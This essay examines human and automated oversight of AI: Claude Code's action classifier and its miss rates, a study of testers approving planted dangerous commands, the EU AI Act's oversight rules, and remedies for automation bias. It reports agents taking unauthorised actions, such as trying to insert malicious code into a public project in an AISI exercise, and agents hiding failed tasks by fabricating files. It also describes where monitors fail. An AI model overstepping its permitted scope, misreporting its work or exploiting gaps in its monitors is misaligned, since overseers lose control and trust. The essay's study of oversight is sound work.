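According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. It can then read files and edit those in the project folder without further review, with a few exceptions. Users can inspect these edits afterwards and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier copies. The second model, called the classifier, assesses almost everything else, including most commands and web requests.

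The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the action before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But on a separate set of 52 real actions that went too far, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

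By default, the classifier treats only the project folder and the online repositories linked to it as trusted. A configuration guide from Anthropic explains how an organisation can add its own trusted services and list its sensitive data and the production systems its customers rely on. When a command would discard any unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code also reports to the classifier whether there are any.

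The classifier also receives the user's messages and checks them for specific consent. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but a request to force-push a named branch does. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. This can fail in long conversations, because Claude Code condenses them and may drop the message. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, stay blocked whatever the user writes.

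Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the output of its commands from the classifier. The explanations might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and the output might contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both also made the classifier less accurate. But without the output, the classifier may be unable to tell whether a job the agent is trying to cancel belongs to the user or a colleague.

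When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Other companies have built similar runtime guards. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes one for the code editor Cursor that can open project files before it decides. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed review and would previously have interrupted someone. The reviewing agent denied seven, and Codex found another way to proceed in four cases and asked the user in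 three.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a prepared environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

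The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The probability of failure on demand, a measure used for industrial plants, was 0.86 for the testers and 0.11 for the check. The check's figure is close to the 0.1 that British guidance assumes for an operator answering an alarm.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's stopping rate did not change over the session. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, although those who approved requests fastest may also have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue cannot explain why testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands near the start. Some may never have read the prompts, and others may have read them without understanding the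 danger.

The study probably understates how well a careful developer can catch dangerous commands. The testers were working with unfamiliar code and had nothing of their own to lose, so they had less reason to look closely and less idea of what was normal. Each also saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% could mean that everyone catches about one in seven, or that one person in seven catches nearly all of them. In the second case, a company could find its careful reviewers and give them the decisions that matter most.

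Planting only one command made the test more realistic in one respect, because dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work and a series of them would have made the testers suspicious. But the swap may have made the classifier's task easier. A clearly dangerous command swapped into an ordinary approval prompt is unlikely to match what the user asked for, and the classifier checks for that kind of mismatch. The agent also did not write the swapped text, so the study does not test whether the classifier shares the blind spots of a related model.

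Anthropic ran the study on its own product and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that an automatic check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent evidence that the check works, especially against hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and he would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach.

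Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and because Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes work themselves, the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous tasks. A model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

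### How much a person adds to the check

Someone might want both safeguards, with a person approving whatever the check lets through. Anthropic published enough figures to estimate the benefit. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that the check allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
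| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check and the tester together stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%) and let 110 through. The check alone stopped 89.0% and let 116 through, so adding the tester stopped six more. The tester alone let 910 through.

With independent errors, the share missed by both would have been:

$$\frac{910}{1053} \times \frac{116}{1053} \approx 0.095$$

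If the check and the testers had made errors independently, together they would have missed about 100 commands and stopped 90.5%. They actually missed 110, which implies a correlation of about 0.09 between their errors. That correlation is low, but it reduces how much the testers add to the check. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). The most likely reason is that some dangerous commands resemble harmless ones, so both miss them.

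Even if the testers' mistakes had been uncorrelated with the machine's, the testers would have stopped only about 16 of the 116. Their low catch rate is the larger problem, because a reviewer who rarely stops anything is of little use even if they make different mistakes from the machine.

The calculation applies to people who see every request. A user who received three requests a day instead of 700 might read them properly, and the higher catch rate early in the sessions somewhat supports this. But 17% is still low, and the study did not test people who receive only a few selected requests.

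### When the user has not stated the limits

Anthropic's earlier test covered only 52 actions, but they were mistakes that the agent had made in real work. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Employees had already stopped some of these actions by refusing them, and someone had flagged the others afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic could not find a fix to the classifier's instructions whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concluded that auto mode is a large improvement for people who had switched off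 the prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

An independent test found much higher miss rates when the user's request left unclear what the agent was allowed to do. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments without saying whose. The answer key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted, but the agent tried to delete someone else's, and the check approved it.

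During these tasks, the three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that fell outside the permitted limits. Yang and colleagues then submitted the same actions again, once with the original request and once with a sentence stating the limits:

| Check | Out-of-scope actions | Missed, limits unstated | Missed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits unstated | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
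|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Calling these failures of judgement is a little unfair, because no reviewer could apply a rule it had never received. But a user would often know the rule, which is an advantage of asking a person. Yang and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how often users would have noticed the wrong target.

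The stated limits also changed what the agents did. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits included, none proposed an out-of-scope action. At least on this benchmark, one sentence from the user at the beginning did more than a check at every step. But the benchmark's requests were deliberately ambiguous, and the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, so the stated limits were complete and correct, while real users will forget some limits and get others wrong.

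Stating the limits did not remove every error. In one run, OpenAI's check classed 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because it rated the possible damage as small or reversible. Recognising that an action breaks the user's rules does not help if the check then approves it because the damage would be minor.

More information about the environment also helps, but mainly when the check has a rule to apply to that information. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, tested Anthropic's check by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the check more context, including whether a repository was public and what rules applied to the data. Its miss rate across the tests fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of cases that Anthropic had not seen, the improved check caught about half of those the earlier version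 had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran one checking procedure with several models. Without stated limits, giving the models the output of earlier commands and details such as each file's owner barely changed the miss rate, which went from 58% to 59%. With stated limits, the same information reduced it from 9% to 1%. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague is useful only if the stated limits cover colleagues' files.

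### Decisions that people still judge for themselves

Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before starting it. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve single actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* suggests that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. A plan describes aims and methods in ordinary language, so a developer can compare it with what they wanted before the work begins.

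But the two rejection rates cannot be compared directly as measures of vigilance. People may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and most single actions deserve approval. A fair comparison would plant the same danger in plans and in prompts, and count how often people stopped it in each. Still, the 39% rejection rate shows that the people who click through prompts are willing to disagree with an agent, and reviewing a plan gives them a natural time to state the limits the check needs.

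People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the period before auto mode, found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had shifted from approving individual actions toward monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action, and should ask whether people are in a position to intervene when it matters.

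The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than this suggests. Users interrupted most often (32% of cases) to give the agent missing technical information or correct it, and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were paying attention to the work, but nobody counted how many dangerous actions they stopped. An interruption may also come too late if the agent has already deleted something that nobody can restore.

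Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode for such work and verifies each step by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same before the agent sends comments on a colleague's code. Companies can also keep auto mode on and require a person's approval for particular commands.

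This advice makes sense if an engineer who knows the system and checks a few important steps does much better than the study's testers, who clicked through dozens of prompts and stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not published a catch rate for such engineers, and the medical and teaching experiments are a reason not to assume that expertise is enough.

An incident in July 2026 shows that careful human review can stop an agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of these runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Most of the actions came from one Anthropic model, Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and the project's maintainer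 refused it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Also, unlike a user approving commands, the maintainer was deciding whether to accept one proposed change to a familiar project and could take time over it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on human vigilance. It is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during tests.

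## The EU AI Act and proposals to make human oversight work

Anthropic could replace its approval prompts by changing a default setting. Companies that sell AI for uses the European Union classifies as high-risk, such as hiring or credit assessment, will have less freedom, because the EU's AI Act will require them to design systems that people can oversee effectively. The Act does not specify how many errors those people must catch, and scholars disagree about whether rules of this kind protect anyone.

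### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the Act's rule on human oversight as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Their oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or both.

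As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

This list doesn't require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop could satisfy it. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition that picks a person out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. But this requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

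A second reviewer can make a large difference when most matches are wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the survey of 41 policies mentioned earlier, reports that Detroit's police chief admitted his force's facial recognition was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose such a system produces 100 matches, and each reviewer confirms all four correct ones and rejects 90% of the wrong ones:

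| Check | Wrong matches confirmed | Correct matches confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 4 | 96% |
| One reviewer | 9.6 | 4 | 71% |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | 1.0 | 4 | 19% |
| Two reviewers, errors correlated at 0.3 | 3.6 | 4 | 47% |

The benefit depends heavily on whether the two reviewers really do work "separately". Two officers who compare the same blurred image with the same suggested face may well make the same mistake. The waiver also allows police to skip the second review, although a wrong match can lead to an arrest. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where officers judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

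### Duties on the system itself

The Act also regulates the system directly, through Article 9 on risk management and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 9, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, keep reviewing them throughout the system's life and make sure the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

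This resembles the order of preference in nuclear and chemical plants, where engineers try to remove a hazard before they rely on people. According to VDE, a German engineering association, Article 9 does not rank the measures, but the standard EN 18228 does, with safe design first and user training last. The article's reference to "risks that cannot be eliminated" also suggests that design comes before controls, though less clearly than the standard.

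Providers must test a system before they sell it, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for which the provider may use backups or fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning after its release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs distort what it learns next. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions, which earlier research had largely neglected.

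A deployer will therefore receive an accuracy figure for the system but not necessarily one for its overseers. The Act requires providers to disclose something close to the error rate in the formula for remaining harm, but it leaves the catch rate unknown. A regulator might argue that Article 9's testing duty also covers oversight, since oversight is one of the measures that reduce risk, but neither article specifies how often an overseer has to succeed.

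### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

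The Annex III duties were due to start in August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amending law, postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will assess systems. The law took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, six days before the original deadline.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A benefits office that buys a system in mid-2027 could therefore use it for three years before Article 14 applies. The amendment also weakened a general training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they have to take measures to support its development.

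The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that the Act has no separate category for AI agents, but that its rules cover them. The duties for high-risk systems apply to an agent only if its use is high-risk, so an agent that writes ordinary software would usually not be subject to Article 14.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that rules like Article 14 assume people can oversee algorithms, an ability most people lack. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an employee rubber-stamp the output. Discretion gives the employee a real choice, but people often use it badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode an algorithm's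 recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Policies that call for meaningful involvement usually also call for the overseer to understand the algorithm. In the experiments Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and sometimes led them to trust incorrect predictions more. He acknowledges some contrary evidence. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that scored families for risk.

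Green also objects that an overseer can make a bad system look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they had chosen to use a poorly tested technology.

He finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it cannot change any sentence, and that if it can, the court's own worries about errors and bias return. The contradiction is weaker than he suggests, because a score may make no difference in one case and still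 matter in others. But he is right that judicial discretion did not improve the score.

Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify the decision in writing. Some uses would be banned however accurate the system was, and he gives police facial recognition as an example. For the rest, the role of the algorithm would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted:

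| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wanted people to oversee the algorithm, it would have to show that they can. Researchers would run experiments with lay people and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires a public meeting and then the City Council's approval before departments use surveillance technology.

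This proposal moves the main human judgement from a caseworker with a few minutes per file to an institution with months to examine the whole system. That makes better use of people, but it cannot correct individual errors once the system is running. It is also an empirical question whether a city council would recognise a flawed algorithm more often than a caseworker recognises a flawed decision. The AI Act's duties on risk and accuracy cover some of what Green asks for, but Articles 9, 14 and 15 do not require public approval or experiments with overseers.

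### Whether the Act can govern automation bias

Under Article 14, overseers must be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak target because, in one of the experiments with warnings described earlier, most participants noticed the AI's errors and still followed its wrong advice.

In their 2025 paper *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the clause puts the duty mainly on providers, although the bias also depends on the setting in which the deployer's staff work. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people interact with AI. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A regulator can easily check that a manual contains a warning, but showing that the warning changed anyone's decisions is much harder.

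Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find it odd that the Act names this one bias but leaves out others, as well as exhaustion and lack of motivation. They describe the list in Article 14 as a loose collection that mixes concrete items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system's limits. The article also requires overseers to understand the output but doesn't mention the input, so an overseer could interpret a score correctly and not realise that the data behind it were wrong. Standards bodies will fill in some of the detail, but courts will ultimately have to decide what "effective" means.

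### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues do not want to abandon oversight before anyone has defined when it works. They propose that an overseer is effective if, and only if, four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only the appearance of control.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, the risk and the available actions.
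- **Self-control:** the overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Someone whose mind wanders during a dull shift watching driverless cars does not meet this condition.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk and has no stronger motive to let it pass.

The conditions help identify what went wrong in earlier cases. The advisers on Britain's school-grades algorithm lacked causal power, because they could not change how the regulator used it. The Lion Air pilots lacked epistemic access, because the faulty sensor also made their instrument readings unreliable. Uber's test driver could see the road and reach the brake, but did not keep her attention on the task.

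Article 14 covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well but barely addresses intentions. Yet a manager who must both fill a vacancy with the best candidate and check the hiring software for unfairness has a conflict of interest. Better job design might improve both motivation and attention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops in which participants helped design oversight jobs, recommends stimulating tasks and real autonomy.

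The definition is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. Whenever an overseer misses an error, someone can say afterwards that a condition was not fully met. The Greek teachers who accepted a mark they could see was wrong had the power and the information to change it, and it is unclear whether they lacked self-control or motivation. Sterz and colleagues accept that their conditions are vague and that researchers still have to establish which measures support which condition. They also leave open how effective oversight must be.

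Maurice Chiodo and colleagues classify the arrangement instead of the person. Their 2025 paper *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* borrows from computability theory, which studies what a machine can compute if it may put questions to an outside source, called an oracle. Here the oracle is a person, and the paper distinguishes three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Mathematical equivalent | Example |
|---|---|---|
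| The person only monitors, in a trivial way | Total function (the machine answers without an oracle) | An employee who never changes the output |
| The person acts once, at the end | Many-one reduction (one question, whose answer is the result) | An official who signs or rejects a drafted decision |
| The person and the AI interact throughout | Turing reduction (many questions, whose answers shape later steps) | A developer who corrects a coding agent as it works |

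A law that only requires a human in the loop treats these arrangements as equivalent, although a person who acts only at the end cannot repair a mistake in how the AI framed the problem. Chiodo and colleagues also classify how such arrangements fail and find that the causes are often outside the person's control. The Waymo car's question from Austin may be an example, because "No" could have answered either half of it. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to recognise such differences when it assigns responsibility. They also argue that assigning legal responsibility unavoidably trades off against explaining technically how the AI reached its result.

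### Overseers who lose their skill

An overseer who meets all four conditions today may not meet them after a year of working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths. The 19 doctors were all experienced.

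Before the endoscopists started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they started using it, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, and the heavier workload could have made the doctors less thorough. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though perhaps long enough to lose the habit of searching carefully. The study measured how well the doctors worked without AI. It did not measure how well they caught the AI's mistakes, but both tasks require much the same ability.

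Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents wear down the people who oversee them, and that this can in turn make the agents worse. Developers often train models on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training can teach an agent to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make its next mistake harder to notice. An agent might also learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to inspect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task hid this by fabricating files or substituting other sources. The full feedback loop they predict is plausible, but they have not demonstrated it.

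Their remedies fall into six groups:

- **Friction:** users record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at risky moments.
- **Better decisions to review:** the agent asks for approval only when an action needs judgement, and presents related actions together.
- **Monitoring of the overseer:** employers plant known errors, and watch for reviews that get faster while approval rates stay the same.
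- **Training:** overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI and learn to notice when their attention is fading.
- **Workload:** overseers take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks.
- **Roles:** nobody who benefits from an approval gives it, and employers drop output targets that discourage careful checking.

Some of these proposals could backfire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that overseers may learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better. Sterz and colleagues see a similar danger in accountability, because someone who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. The Polish study also raises doubts about regular practice. The centres still performed almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so if the drop reflects lost skill, that much unassisted work did not prevent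 it.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that nobody has yet demonstrated alignment (AI that reliably pursues the aims people intend) good enough to make oversight unnecessary, and that training on users' preferences cannot produce it if those users reward fluent, agreeable answers. This argument is convincing for systems trained mainly on approval, but less convincing for systems trained on outcomes a computer can check.

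### Which remedies researchers have tested

Mitchell and colleagues ran no trials of their remedies, but other researchers have tested some of them, or measures like them:

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Mixed results |
| General warning about errors | Fewer errors in two of three experiments |
| Reliability signal for each case | A gain of 7.6 points in one trial with physicians, who also saw the model's benchmark accuracy |
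| Practice with the system's errors | Helps people recognise later errors, but does not eliminate automation bias |
| Explanations of the output | Little benefit, and sometimes more trust in wrong answers |
| Breaks | Less fading of attention in vigilance experiments |
| Restricting the person to a short list of likely answers | Higher accuracy on certain tasks |

The short list uses a method called conformal prediction, which Sterz and colleagues describe. Instead of giving one answer for a case $X$, the system gives a set of answers $C(X)$ that contains the correct one, $Y$, with at least a chosen probability:

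$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The system decides when the set contains a single answer, and a person chooses when it contains several. People therefore spend their time on the cases where the system is uncertain, and cannot replace a good answer with one that the system has ruled out. But they also cannot choose the correct answer when it is missing from the set, which can happen in up to 5% of cases if $\alpha$ is 0.05. The guarantee holds only on average, and may fail if new cases differ from those used to calibrate the system.

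Most of these tests lasted a single session, so they show little about whether a remedy still works after months of use, when the loss of skill and attention should matter most. Changes to roles, rotation and incentives may be the most promising remedies for that loss, but testing them requires an employer willing to reorganise work and measure the result.

### Reasons for oversight beyond catching errors

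Some arguments for human involvement would still apply even if people caught few mistakes. One is accountability, the duty to explain and justify a decision. A family whose benefits stop can ask an official for reasons, and the official can face consequences for a bad answer, but software cannot be held accountable in this way.

But an official can answer for a decision only if they could have made a different one. On Sterz and colleagues' account, someone is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, three of the four conditions for effective oversight. People seem to sense this, since *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to a drone crash, than those with one. Appointing a powerless overseer therefore provides someone to blame, as in Elish's moral crumple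 zone, without making anyone properly accountable.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes asking, for each failure, which part of the system's design failed and who must answer for it. This distinguishes an overseer who neglected a power they had from one who never had it because of the system's design. If the overseer and the organisation that deployed the system could both have prevented the harm, Sterz and colleagues hold both responsible.

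Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, has people review decisions that are challenged rather than every output. The EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and 12 of the policies in Green's survey give people the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. Reviewing a challenge is easier than checking every output because the complaint identifies the disputed point and may include facts the system never had. Green objects that the burden falls on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to complain. If one in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals and reviewers correct 80% of those cases, only 8% of the errors are corrected, so a right to appeal is worth having but cannot replace a low error rate.

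The argument from legitimacy concerns what governments owe the people they govern. Green accepts that some decisions require ethical judgement about a person's circumstances, which fixed rules cannot supply, and he cites research in which people found being evaluated by algorithms dehumanising. This supports having people make such decisions from the start. It gives less support to having an official approve an algorithm's answer, because the official may never consider the circumstances that made human judgement necessary.

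Tosin Adewumi and colleagues take a broader position in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, a 2025 paper that offers 12 arguments and replies to six counterarguments. They distinguish three levels of autonomy and argue that nobody should allow the highest, where an AI can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight, because the risks are too great. By that definition, neither a Waymo car nor the F-16's collision-avoidance system is fully autonomous, because people set its objectives. Someone could therefore accept their position and still remove people from every individual braking decision. The position rules out systems whose aims nobody can set, inspect or change. Controlling a system's aims still requires people to notice when those aims have changed, which would be especially hard with an agent that has learned what its overseers do not inspect.

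## Proposals to build domain knowledge into the system

Most remedies for weak human oversight are meant to help people check AI systems better. Engineers can instead try to reduce the need for checking by building knowledge of the field into the system. They can put that knowledge inside the AI model, through training, instructions or reference material. They can also put it in the engineering around the model, by limiting where the system operates, checking its actions with a runtime guard and giving it a safe state to return to. A rule outside the model is much easier to verify than anything the model has learned, but engineers first have to write the rule down and measure whatever it depends on.

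### Inside the model or around it

Suppose a pharmacy wants to stop an AI assistant from recommending two drugs that interact dangerously. The developer could train the model on known interactions, instruct it to look for them, or give it a drug reference to consult. Alternatively, an ordinary program could check every recommendation against a table and block the dangerous pairs. The model might flag a danger missing from the table, such as one that depends on a remark the patient made in passing. But a pharmacist can read the table and confirm that the program applies it, while nobody can tell from inspecting a model what it will recommend to the next patient.

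Each way of putting knowledge into the model has a known weakness. Developers train language models to suppress harmful answers, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that this training will always be imperfect because the models have huge numbers of individually rare defects. If 10,000 defects each cause a failure once in a million uses, together they cause failures in about 1% of uses, and correcting 100 of them lowers the rate only to 0.99%. Training can do better than this because one round may remove many related defects, but the rare ones remain hard to find. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the same problem with instructions and with fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task.

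A system given reference material invents fewer facts, but the material creates other problems. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that an answer with a citation looks well supported even when the cited passage does not justify it. A document can also contain hostile instructions, which many systems fail to distinguish from material they are only meant to read.

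Limiting a system's operating domain reduces the knowledge it needs. Utah did this when it kept controlled substances off its list of renewable drugs, and California did it when it took Waymo's cars off freeways. Such a limit works best when software can enforce it, as it can with a list of drugs, and is less dependable when the system itself has to detect that it has left the domain.

### "Safe use of AI" or "safe AI"

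Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to aim for the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They argue that justifying trust in a critical system takes more than passing tests. Engineers must also know how the system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires, and they set this out in an assurance case, a documented argument with evidence. They can do this for conventional software because they know exactly how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby's longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), considers that level of understanding infeasible for AI. They would therefore treat the AI as an untrusted component and make safety depend as far as possible on parts that engineers understand.

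How far that is possible depends on how much of the system is AI. They describe a continuum from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything":

| System | Main safeguards | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly conventional engineering with some AI, such as a self-driving car | Guards made of conventional software, or of AI that differs from the main system | The guard may itself need AI to perceive the road |
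| Built for one purpose with AI made for it, such as logistics | Hazard analysis based on the purpose, guards, several layers of defence | The whole can fail through its complexity, even if no part does |
| Mostly a general language model with a thin layer of other software | External checks, probably using more AI | Developers are tempted to rely on the model to restrain itself |
| A general language model acting as an agent, for example in programming or research | External monitoring, and measures outside the system | Correct behaviour is hard to specify or check |

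The argument is strongest for systems like the self-driving car, whose hazards engineers can list and whose guard can apply physical laws. It is weakest for general agents, because a guard for an agent that writes letters or software would have to judge whether the work is right, which would probably require AI. Claude Code's automatic check is a guard of this kind, and it missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands.

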